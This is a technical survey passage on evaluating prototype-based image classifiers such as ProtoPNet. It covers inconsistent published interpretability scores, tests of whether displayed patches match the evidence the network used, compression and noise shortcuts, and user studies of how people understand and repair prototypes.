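### Why published scores don't transfer

Published scores for ProtoPNet on CUB vary widely. Carretero and colleagues list a consistency of 28.3 and a stability of 56.7, while Jia and colleagues list about twice the consistency (56.0) but a lower stability (42.0).

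| Source of the scores | Encoder | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 15.1 | 53.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 21.2 | 58.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 31.6 | 60.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | Probably ResNet-50, first trained on iNaturalist | 84.0% | 56.0 | 42.0 |

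Carretero and colleagues reused earlier results where they could. Their ProtoPNet scores exactly match the ResNet-152 row, but the 79.2% accuracy they give for ProtoPNet in another table matches ResNet-34. Their own network, OPAL, uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, so its 22-point lead over ProtoPNet in consistency reflects a change of encoder as well as method.

Jia and colleagues don't say which encoder they used for their interpretability scores, but the accuracy in their component tests matches their results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. This encoder could explain much of the lower stability. Huang and colleagues measured a stability of 45.8 for ProtoPool and 48.5 for Deformable ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 trained the same way, both close to the 42.0 that Jia and colleagues list for ProtoPNet.

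The encoder doesn't explain the higher consistency so easily, since those two networks scored only 34.6 and 39.7. Cropping is also an unlikely cause, because Carretero and colleagues crop photographs to the bird, as do Jia and colleagues. OPAL uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, while AMP, the network of Jia and colleagues, uses images of 448 by 448. A box of 72 by 72 pixels covers only 2.6% of the larger image, which should make consistency harder to achieve. Jia and colleagues may have enlarged the box or changed the threshold, but they don't report the box size, the threshold or the amount of noise.

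Other entries in their table also suggest a different procedure. They give consistency scores for Stanford Cars, which, according to Carretero and colleagues, has no part labels, and for three ordinary classifiers that have no prototypes. They don't explain how they calculated either set of scores.

*Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, tests a network that, like ProtoPNet, compares patches with prototypes by straight-line distance. With a ResNet-50 on CUB, the paper reports a consistency of 92.93 and a stability of 45.63. The stability is similar to the later paper's figure for ProtoPNet, but the consistency is 37 points higher.

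Even the gaps between networks differ from paper to paper. With ResNet-152, Huang and colleagues found that TesNet scored 20.3 points higher than ProtoPNet in consistency and 3.3 points higher in stability. Jia and colleagues reported that TesNet scored 5.5 points higher than ProtoPNet in consistency and 0.2 points lower in stability.

The number of prototypes can also affect the results. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) scores its method with three prototypes per class and reports that using more would increase its advantage. It uses the "base version" of Huang and colleagues' benchmark, which implies that other versions exist. A fair comparison would retrain every network with the same encoder and images, then score them all with the same code.

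### What part labels can't show

Measuring consistency, stability or purity requires images with labelled parts, which few datasets have. CUB was the only one of Carretero and colleagues' five datasets with such labels. Huang and colleagues also used PartImageNet, a set of everyday images with labelled parts. But most published scores are for bird images, so they provide little evidence about whether prototypes for X-rays or heart recordings keep a stable meaning.

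Part labels show where a prototype activates, but not which feature it responds to there. A prototype that always activates on the beak might respond to its shape, its colour or the edge between the beak and the sky. Conversely, a prototype for speckled brown feathers might activate on the back, wing or breast of the same bird. It would fail the consistency test even if it always activated on speckles and helped to identify the species.

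*LucidPPN* (2024) describes a network that processes colour separately from shape and texture. The paper also tests reliance on colour by randomly changing the hues in CUB photographs while preserving their apparent brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, which shows that it relies heavily on colour, while the branch of LucidPPN that ignores colour stayed at 80.3%. None of the part-based scores measures whether a prototype consistently responds to the same colour, but CUB's colour attributes could help to test this.

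A network can also score well because its training resembles the test. LucidPPN, which is trained to align prototypes with object parts found by a separate network, has the highest consistency in Carretero and colleagues' comparison, at 71.2. PIP-Net, which trains on pairs of altered images, has the highest stability, at 89.7. These methods may produce better prototypes, but their scores are less independent evidence of that than scores from a network trained without such help.

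Finally, consistency can favour duplicates over variety. Ten copies of the beak prototype from the ten-photograph example would score 100. Replacing nine of them with prototypes for nine other parts, each of which fell on its part in 70% of photographs, would cover far more of the bird but lower the score to 10. Researchers therefore also need to report a measure of diversity, such as OPAL's spatial collapse score.

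## Whether the displayed patch is what the network used

Scores such as consistency and stability depend on the assumption that the box drawn on a photograph marks the pixels that determine a prototype's similarity score. If pixels outside the box also affect the similarity score, a prototype whose box always lands on the beak may depend on something other than the beak. Researchers have tested this assumption by altering pixels inside and outside the box and measuring how the similarity score changes.

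### From a grid cell to a box

Each patch vector in ProtoPNet's grid nominally stands for one small square of the photograph, about 2% of its area. But every layer of the encoder combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the region that can affect a vector, called its receptive field, grows with depth. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the receptive field covers the whole photograph for most encoders in earlier prototype networks, and about 70% of it for VGG-19, which has the smallest.

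ProtoPNet draws the box by enlarging its grid of similarities, without taking the receptive field into account. Interpolation adds no information about individual pixels, even though the enlarged map looks smooth and detailed. The method also relies on each cell depending mainly on the pixels directly beneath it, which training does not guarantee. If the encoder's last layer swapped the rows and columns of the grid, every class score would stay the same because max pooling discards location, but most of the boxes would move to the wrong part of the photograph.

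The box can mislead even when the map is right. If two distant cells have nearly equal similarities, the smallest box around both also covers everything between them. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, give an example where the map highlights only background, but the box around the highlights includes the subject.

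Measures of spatial diversity have the same weakness, because two prototypes that peak in different cells may still depend on many of the same pixels. OPAL's low spatial collapse score shows that its prototypes peak in different places, but not that they use different evidence.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map correctly marks the pixels behind a similarity score, blanking out those pixels should lower the score. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) masked up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest, and measured how much similarity remained at the original grid position.

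They compared the enlarged maps with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the encoder. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the results over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), introduced in *This looks more like that* (2021), divides the score among the values in the preceding layer and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

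In ProtoTree, the decision-tree network, the enlarged maps mostly missed the relevant pixels. Averaged over deletions of up to 2% of a CUB test photograph, 95% of the similarity remained when the deleted pixels were chosen with these maps, and 65% when they were chosen with PRP. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, at 71% against 61%. Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird, so even a misplaced patch was likely to cover part of it.

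The choice of map also changes what the network seems to have learned. The enlarged maps placed 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background, where a prototype counts as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels fall on the bird. With PRP, the figure was 0.5%, or a single prototype. Some background prototypes are probably real, though, since switching to PRP in ProtoPNet with VGG-19 reduced their share only from 15.4% to 10%. An inaccurate map can also hide a bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite the PRP paper for cases where ProtoPNet's maps hid a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark.

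These deletions suggest that a vector may depend mostly on a small area even if its receptive field covers the whole photograph. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the pixels in PRP's order reduced the similarity of prototypes to below a fifth of its original value. The same reduction took about 7% of the pixels in ProtoTree and the VGG-19 version. However, deletion shows only that the removed pixels were necessary, and the score may depend on other pixels too. Scattered blank pixels could also disrupt the encoder in ways that no natural photograph would.

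*Keep the Faith* (2023) instead estimates Shapley values, which measure how much each part of the image changes the similarity score, on average, when added to different sets of other parts. Its explanations beat ProtoPNet's by a factor of more than 1,000 on a standard measure of how far a score falls when the top-ranked pixels are altered. A ratio that large suggests ProtoPNet's maps scored close to zero.

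PRP and SmoothGrad are applied to a trained network, so they don't reduce its accuracy. But prototype networks were supposed to make such post-hoc methods unnecessary, and how well the methods perform depends on the test. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* started from random noise and restored the image's pixels in the order given by each map. PRP recovered the similarity faster than the enlarged map on a shortened ResNet-18, scoring 0.95 against 0.88, but did worse on a shortened ResNet-50, scoring 0.34 against 0.42.

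### Changing the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes outside the displayed patch affect a prototype's similarity score. For each test image, they took the most active prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then searched for small changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would have no effect.

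They also tried two remedies. One is to cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The other is an alignment loss, which penalises any change in the similarity map when each image is passed through the network a second time with everything outside the box masked. For each network with a ResNet-34 encoder, the table compares standard training with the variant that did best on the benchmark. Location change is 0% if the box stays in place and 100% if the old and new boxes don't overlap.

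| Network | Training | Location change | Similarity lost | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| | With remedies | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | Standard | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| | With remedies | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
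| | With remedies | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Standard | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| | With remedies | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

ProtoPNet's similarity score fell by almost a quarter when only pixels outside the box were changed, which shows that the box leaves out pixels that can affect the score. The search looked for the most damaging change, so the figure doesn't measure how much an ordinary background contributes.

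The remedies did not reduce accuracy in these variants. Random masking alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6% and reduced the lost similarity to 5.0%. The alignment loss lengthens training by about 40%, and at its highest weight, combined with masking, it lowered ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%. Neither remedy helped ProtoPool much.

TesNet's perpendicular prototypes don't seem to explain its good result. When Sacha and colleagues removed the orthogonality penalty, the lost similarity fell slightly, from 3.4% to 2.2%, and it fell to 1.6% when they also removed the term that separates classes. They suggest that the advantage comes from TesNet's use of dot products. Part of it may reflect the networks' different similarity scales. ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity falls steeply near a prototype, so the same shift in the latent space can cause very different percentage losses in the two networks.

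### Invisible noise and compression

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* tests whether patches that look alike to a person are also similar in ProtoPNet's representation, and the reverse. One experiment adds noise to a photo of a bird, which moves a prototype's best match to an unrelated part of the bird, for example from the head to the stomach. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to see.

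The researchers tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most active prototypes in each. They counted an attempt as successful if they could make at least one of the five match another location better than its original one. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. In the examples they show, the network still recognised the species, so a user would see a correct answer with a nonsensical explanation.

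Training on images with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Such noise has to be computed for a particular network, so it mainly matters where someone has a reason to deceive the user.

Compression is a more ordinary problem. The researchers picked 100 of the 200 species in CUB at random and saved their training photographs as low-quality JPEG files, which leave faint marks that people barely notice. A dataset could acquire such a pattern by accident if its images came from different sources. They then trained ProtoPNet with three encoders:

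| Encoder | Test images compressed like the training images | Original test images | Original test images, after training with random compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use the compression marks as a clue to the species. Without the marks, similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes became the most active. Yet the explanations had shown a bird's head next to a similar head, with no sign that compression mattered.

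For the last column, the researchers compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so the compression marks no longer helped identify the species. Accuracy on the original photographs was within two percentage points of that of networks trained without compression (75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%). The similarities also became more stable, though not completely stable. This remedy takes little effort, but it works only against a clue that the developers already suspect.

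### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet, the network proposed in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, restricts the pixels that can affect each vector by cutting the encoder off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find the exact region that can affect each vector, and therefore its similarity to a prototype. The network displays that region instead of a box from an enlarged map.

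The smallest receptive field in the main comparison covers 9.7% of the image on average, roughly a square of 70 by 70 pixels in a standard photograph. The table shows results on uncropped CUB photographs.

| Encoder | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut after the fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 45.0 |
| VGG-16, cut after the fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 46.4 |
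| VGG-13, cut after the fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% | 42.5 |
| VGG-16, cut after the fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 51.6 |
| VGG-19, cut after the fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 64.2 |

Accuracy fell by almost five points and stability also dropped when the receptive field was reduced from 70.4% to 9.7% of the image, although the encoders also differ in depth. The guarantee is less informative when the field is large. A field that covers half the photograph rules out the other half, but it is too large to identify a specific part, such as the beak.

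In these networks, the method used to draw the box also affects published interpretability scores. With the VGG-16 encoder cut after the fifth pooling layer, correcting the box to follow the receptive field instead of the enlarged map raised consistency from 44.1 to 69.5, although the network and box size stayed the same. With a shortened ResNet-50, the correction lowered consistency from 53.5 to 47.9. A low consistency score may therefore reflect a misplaced box as well as an inconsistent prototype.

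### Vision transformers

Many recent networks encode images with a vision transformer, which cuts each image into small patches and processes them with many self-attention layers like the one in DAPL. Every vector can therefore depend on the whole image from the first layer.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this dependence by encoding each explained region with the rest of the image removed. They tested each network with its original weights and then after retraining its last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracy on CUB.

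| Network | Whole image encoded | Regions encoded alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

The drop before retraining overstates how much the networks depend on the rest of the image, because their encoders had never processed an isolated region. PDiscoFormer, which divides each object into a fixed set of parts, recovered almost all its accuracy after retraining. ProtoViT's large drop was also partly due to its choice of regions, since it reached 44.8% with the larger parts that Tomczyk and colleagues use in their network. But even after retraining, the three networks that match individual prototypes stayed at least 28 percentage points below their original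 accuracy, so their displayed regions contain much less of the evidence than the explanations imply.

A second test changes the image instead of the encoder. When the researchers replaced a part's pixels with a uniform colour, the part kept 66% to 86% of its original evidence in the five networks. That evidence may not all come from elsewhere in the image, because some similarity scores are well above zero even for a blank patch.

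The paper's own network, IsoPartFormer, provides a better-controlled comparison. It divides the object into six parts, encodes each one separately, and compares it with a learned prototype for each class. The class score is the sum of these comparisons and further terms for pairs of parts. After a part's pixels were removed, the network retained 86.0% of that part's evidence with ordinary self-attention between parts, but only 5.9% when the parts were encoded in isolation. Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points across birds, aircraft and cars, and by 0.7 points on CUB with the largest encoder (from 92.6% to 91.9%).

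The isolated contributions also predicted the effect of removing a part from the image. The rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and that effect was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks. A part's contribution still depends somewhat on the rest of the image, because IsoPartFormer uses the whole image to decide where each part begins and ends, and it weights each part by its share of the object's area.

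Encoding patches separately doesn't guarantee useful explanations. SOP, another network in the comparison, encodes groups of patches separately, and only 1.7% of its evidence changed when other regions were removed. Yet the correlation between the contributions shown in its explanations and the actual effects was 0.04.

### What an accurate box leaves unexplained

ProtoPNet and similar networks compute the class score from the prototype similarities by construction, and none of these experiments contradicts that. But this doesn't mean that a person can look at two matched patches and see what made them similar, even if the box is exact. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, a match doesn't show whether the network responded to shape, colour or texture.

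Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show the difference with ProtoViT. They trained it on CUB, replaced its bird prototypes with the closest-matching patches from photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the network. Accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three encoders, but from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a least auklet, a small seabird, is the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of 4.

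The network computes its answer from similarities to cars, so the explanation is correct in a narrow sense, but it doesn't help anyone understand how to recognise a least auklet. Accuracy is probably high partly because similarities to 2,000 varied reference vectors preserve much of the information in an encoding, whatever those vectors depict. The final layer can then learn new weights for these similarities.

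Mismatches like car prototypes in a bird classifier can also occur without any manipulation. PIP-Net is meant to reject unfamiliar images, for example, but when Baniecki and Biecek trained it on skin lesions and bone X-rays, the networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

Representativeness terms and diversity penalties can't ensure that the displayed patch shows what the network used, because they depend on images only through their encodings. If the encodings were randomly shuffled among the training images, R₁, R₂ and every penalty on the distances between prototypes would keep the same values. These terms constrain where the vectors lie, but not which visible features determine their positions.

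In a simplified version of the compression experiment, an encoder gives each patch a single number, adding 1 if the patch shows a red head and 3 if it has compression marks. A compressed red head is then at 4, and projection places a prototype exactly there, so its representativeness term is zero. A second prototype at 0 is far enough away to satisfy a typical diversity penalty. The user sees a red head, but the prototype at 4 responds mainly to compression. A clean photograph of the same red head is at 1 and has a similarity of only 0.1 to that prototype, while a compressed patch of leaves is at 3 and has a similarity of 0.7.

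The classification error doesn't correct this either if compression helps to predict the species. A decoder gives some protection because it must rebuild the picture from the encoding, but it doesn't determine how much each feature counts towards a distance. The remedies that helped in these experiments all act on pixels. Random compression and masking train the encoder to ignore particular changes, while smaller receptive fields or isolated parts stop some pixels from having any effect.

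None of these approaches identifies the feature that two patches share. A more direct approach is to change one property of an image at a time, such as its hue, texture or shape, and record how its similarity to each prototype changes. Xu-Darme and colleagues consider this useful but report that some matches remain unintelligible. They conclude that basing decisions on distances in a latent space isn't enough to make a network interpretable, and they warn that ranking prototype networks by accuracy could favour those with more abstract features.

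## Whether people understand and can use prototypes

To find out whether people understand prototypes and can use them, researchers have to show them to people and test what they can do with them. Tests that use part labels or deleted pixels only measure how a network behaves. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the best way to assess explanations is to have domain experts use them on real tasks, but researchers rarely do this because of the cost and effort. Most studies have instead used paid online workers and photographs of birds, cars and everyday objects.

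### Trust in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study, with nearly 1,000 participants. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that don't use prototypes: GradCAM, which highlights influential areas of an image after the network has classified it, and BagNet, which classifies an image from many small patches. In the agreement task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. For the prototype networks, they also rated how similar each prototype looked to the region it matched. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for several possible classes and had to pick the correct class.

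The explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and people could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. This conclusion covers all four methods, so the problem isn't specific to prototypes. In ProtoPNet, it could arise because the network can produce a row of matching patches for any class, including a wrong one. The heads of several sparrow species are similar, for example, so each match looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know which small differences matter.

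People's judgments of which patches are similar also differed from the networks' scores. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from *HIVE* in which ProtoTree gives similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may not look alike to a person.

Davoodi and colleagues argue that this design's detailed ratings are unreliable when people have no shared idea of what each step on the scale means. They also object that participants saw ProtoPNet's potentially misleading rectangles and had to judge bird species they probably didn't know. Another objection is that *HIVE* grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, which the network adds up to reach its decision.

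These objections weaken the similarity ratings more than the finding about trust. Similarity scores would help a user work out which class the network chose, but not whether that class is correct.

### Good prototypes with poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues tested whether a prototype shows something recognisable, whether it looks like the region it matches, and whether people can follow the decision. They trained six prototype networks, all developed by other researchers, on images of birds, cars and seven groups of cats and dogs, using the same type of encoder for each. As a baseline, they added ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters them without labels.

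The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test. They saw an outline around the area where activation exceeded 70%, instead of a rectangle. To judge recognisability, they compared two prototypes from different networks and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype had to contain parts that identify the subject, and nothing else. To judge similarity, they made the same choice between two pairs of images, each consisting of a prototype and its match. The researchers collected judgements on 1,304 pairs of prototypes and 1,984 pairs of matches.

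| Method | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | Not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted most prototypes but fewer than half of the matches, whichever network produced them. TesNet's large lead over ProtoPNet on prototypes (first column) nearly disappears on matches (second column). When participants in a separate test had to choose one pair, they chose TesNet's match over ProtoPNet's in 49.6% of cases. A recognisable prototype therefore doesn't ensure that the network finds the same thing in a new photograph.

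The similarity percentages may be somewhat too low. Participants were told to select the pair whose regions were closer to each other, and to select both pairs if both were similar. Someone who followed the first instruction strictly would not select a good match if the other one was better.

Poor matches may arise because, as Davoodi and colleagues point out, a classifier only needs an image to be closer to the prototypes of the correct class than to those of other classes. A prototype and its matching patch don't have to look alike. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs with only one prototype per class, although its prototypes and their matches had very little in common.

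The "good" ratings are also limited, because participants judged whether a patch showed an identifying part of a bird or a car and didn't need to know species or car models. A clear picture of a bird's head could be rated "good" even if the network used it to separate two species with nearly identical heads.

### Following the sum without the pictures

Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people can follow a network's decision by showing them the ten most active prototypes for an image. Each prototype came with its match, a relative confidence and a class number instead of the class name. Participants then guessed which class the network had chosen, and they were right at least 85% of the time for every network except ProtoPool.

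These high scores are weak evidence that participants understood the pictures. Participants were told to look at the class numbers and that the network's choice depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If most of the ten prototypes have the same number and high confidence, anyone can guess the answer without looking at the birds. The test shows that people can follow a short weighted sum. It doesn't contradict the finding of *HIVE*, because a person can correctly predict a network's choice without knowing that the choice is wrong.

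The researchers also excluded every image that the model would have classified differently using only its ten most active prototypes. On CUB, ten prototypes preserved only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes preserved only 39%. Participants did poorly on the remaining ProtoPool decisions. Because ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, the researchers listed three class numbers next to each prototype. Sharing reduces the total number of prototypes, but here it made individual decisions harder to follow.

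### Guessing the class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed fifteen users a set of prototypes without class labels and asked them to guess which of ten everyday classes it represented. The users were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, where random guessing would give 10%.

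The task was easy for ProtoPNet because its prototypes for everyday objects often show the whole object. For example, two of the ten prototypes for "snowmobile" contain the entire vehicle. In ProtoTree, each prototype is a test at a branch of the tree rather than part of a particular class, and those near the top sort many classes at once. The prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" reminded the researchers of an aeroplane until the last one, which shows snow.

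ProtoTree did worse than ProtoPNet here but better in Davoodi and colleagues' test of individual prototypes. The two results are compatible because a patch can clearly show a wing or a wheel without indicating which class the tree will choose. Davoodi and colleagues excluded ProtoTree from their decision test and cited *HIVE*, where people had been able to follow the tree structure.

In a second task, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues told users the class and asked whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, so on average fewer than three per class were fully useful. Two or three informative pictures were apparently enough for users to score almost perfectly on the guessing task, so that task could reveal little about whether the other prototypes added anything.

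The users also judged redundancy, marking 15% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20.6% of ProtoTree's as non-redundant. These figures are hard to interpret because, as Sinhamahapatra and colleagues point out, users may call a prototype non-redundant either when it shows something new or when it shows nothing meaningful and so repeats nothing. A patch of empty background could therefore count in favour of diversity.

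When they inspected the prototypes themselves, they found clearer duplication. Five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, show its neck. They also built an artificial dataset with three classes, each consisting of two shapes that appear in no other class. ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, but it learned two similar ones instead of one for each shape. One shape was enough to identify the class, so training did not push the network to learn the other.

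### Predicting where a prototype will match

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict a match instead of a class. Their network keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and learns 1,024 prototypes without class labels. It assigns each location in an image to exactly one prototype and uses at most 16 prototypes per image. They compared it with PIP-Net and CFM, a dictionary of visual features built on an encoder trained on images and text.

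The study had 120 participants, recruited through the platform Clickworker, who didn't know which method had produced each prototype. Each participant answered 42 questions about birds, cars and the more varied images of PartImageNet. In half of the questions, participants rated how consistently a prototype's example patches showed the same feature, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other half, they saw a prototype's example patches next to a new image with four marked regions, and had to choose the region that the method had assigned to that prototype, or "none of the above".

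| Images | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| CUB birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |

The table gives the share of regions that participants identified correctly. (The paper's main text gives CFM's overall score as 53%.) DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net on birds was not statistically significant. With four regions to choose from, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so people learned something from the prototypes of all three methods. But even with DisParQ, they misidentified nearly a third of the regions.

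Participants also rated DisParQ the most consistent overall, significantly above CFM and PIP-Net. Its advantage was clearest on birds. On cars, it scored significantly higher than CFM but not PIP-Net, and on PartImageNet, participants rated all three methods similarly low. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that the consistency of parts is harder to judge in such varied images. Participants still identified 69.3% of DisParQ's regions on PartImageNet, so they could often predict its matches even though its prototypes seemed inconsistent to them.

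The number of participants makes the evidence look broader than it is. For the consistency ratings, each of three versions of the survey used seven prototypes per method, for a total of 21 per method and seven per dataset. The statistical tests compare participants' average scores, so they show that other people would probably judge these prototypes the same way, but not that another sample of prototypes would produce the same ranking.

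*ProDG* (2026) reports a smaller study with prototypes that an image generator produces without any training data. Unpaid volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how closely the prototypes resembled the input and how coherent they were, then used them to classify images. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. Beating chance is a weak test, since people using CFM also did so in the DisParQ study, even though it misled them about half the time.

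### Letting users repair prototypes

If people can tell that a prototype is unclear, they may be able to correct it. Elhadri and colleagues describe two systems that use human feedback to do this. In ProtoPDebug, users flag prototypes that rely on a misleading clue, and an extra loss term keeps the network from learning them again. The R3 framework (unrelated to the loss terms R₁ and R₂) trains a second model to predict which prototypes people prefer, then uses those predictions to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes.

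Both systems need prototypes with a single clear meaning. A user can't sensibly accept or reject a prototype that responds to heads in some photographs and wings in others. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, present YoursProtoP, an extension of PIP-Net that lets the user split such a prototype in two:

1. The user decides that a prototype is inconsistent and labels its example patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
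2. The system copies the weights that detect the prototype, along with its weights for each class.
3. Training adjusts only the original and the copy, so that one responds to A and the other to B.
4. The system resets the class weights of both prototypes and trains them again for one pass through the data.

The user's labels give the original prototype and its identical copy different updates. The loss for a labelled patch is −log p, where p is the original's share of the patch if the label is A and the copy's share if it is B. A patch's shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one leaves less for the other. A further term penalises the original or the copy if its share of a patch that belongs to another prototype exceeds about 9.5%.

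Michalski and colleagues tested the system with 54 people on the platform Prolific, 18 for each of three datasets. Each person saw the ten prototypes that an automatic search had ranked most inconsistent. The search looks for prototypes whose example patches form at least two separate groups in the latent space.

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on the labels | Agreement between users and the automatic grouping |
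|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 92% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 78% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 54% |

The work took six to ten minutes per person and about 95 to 120 decisions. People largely agreed on which patches belong together for birds and cars. Agreement was low for pets, possibly because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which a single split can't separate.

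The paper also reports that splitting the selected bird prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. These splits were based on the automatic grouping, not the users' labels. Users agreed closely with the automatic grouping on birds, which suggests that their own splits would do about as well, but also that they added little there.

The evidence that people benefited comes from their own ratings. Immediately after labelling the patches themselves, they rated whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one. Nobody rated a sham repair for comparison, such as a split based on random labels. The study also didn't test whether the repaired prototypes helped anyone predict the network's decisions or spot its mistakes.

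Repair can also reduce accuracy. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as Michalski and colleagues split more prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can make predictions worse when the features that help the network don't match human intuition, and that a hostile user could corrupt the network.

Splitting prototypes doesn't remove duplicates and may create them. If a network already has a prototype for heads, splitting another prototype into one for heads and one for wings leaves the network with two for heads. A user who wants a diverse set would also have to merge or delete prototypes.

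People could instead choose the prototypes from the start. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human-chosen prototypes with ones selected by an algorithm, for an agent that drives a car in a racing game. The explanation of each action shows typical situations in which the agent acts the same way. In a study with two groups of 25 people, the algorithm's prototypes received about the same ratings as the human-chosen ones for acceleration and slightly lower ratings for the other actions. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which human-chosen prototypes helped people predict both an agent's successes and its failures. Choosing prototypes by hand becomes impractical when there are many situations to look through.

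### Whether diversity helps people

Only Jia and colleagues asked people directly about diversity. Fifty participants rated explanations from AMP, whose prototypes have to stay perpendicular, and from ProtoPNet and TesNet. They judged whether the highlighted regions were distinct, whether the evidence was enough to recognise the object, and whether the explanation left out unnecessary material. Jia and colleagues report that AMP did significantly better than the other two. The paper's text doesn't give average ratings or describe the statistical test or how participants were recruited.

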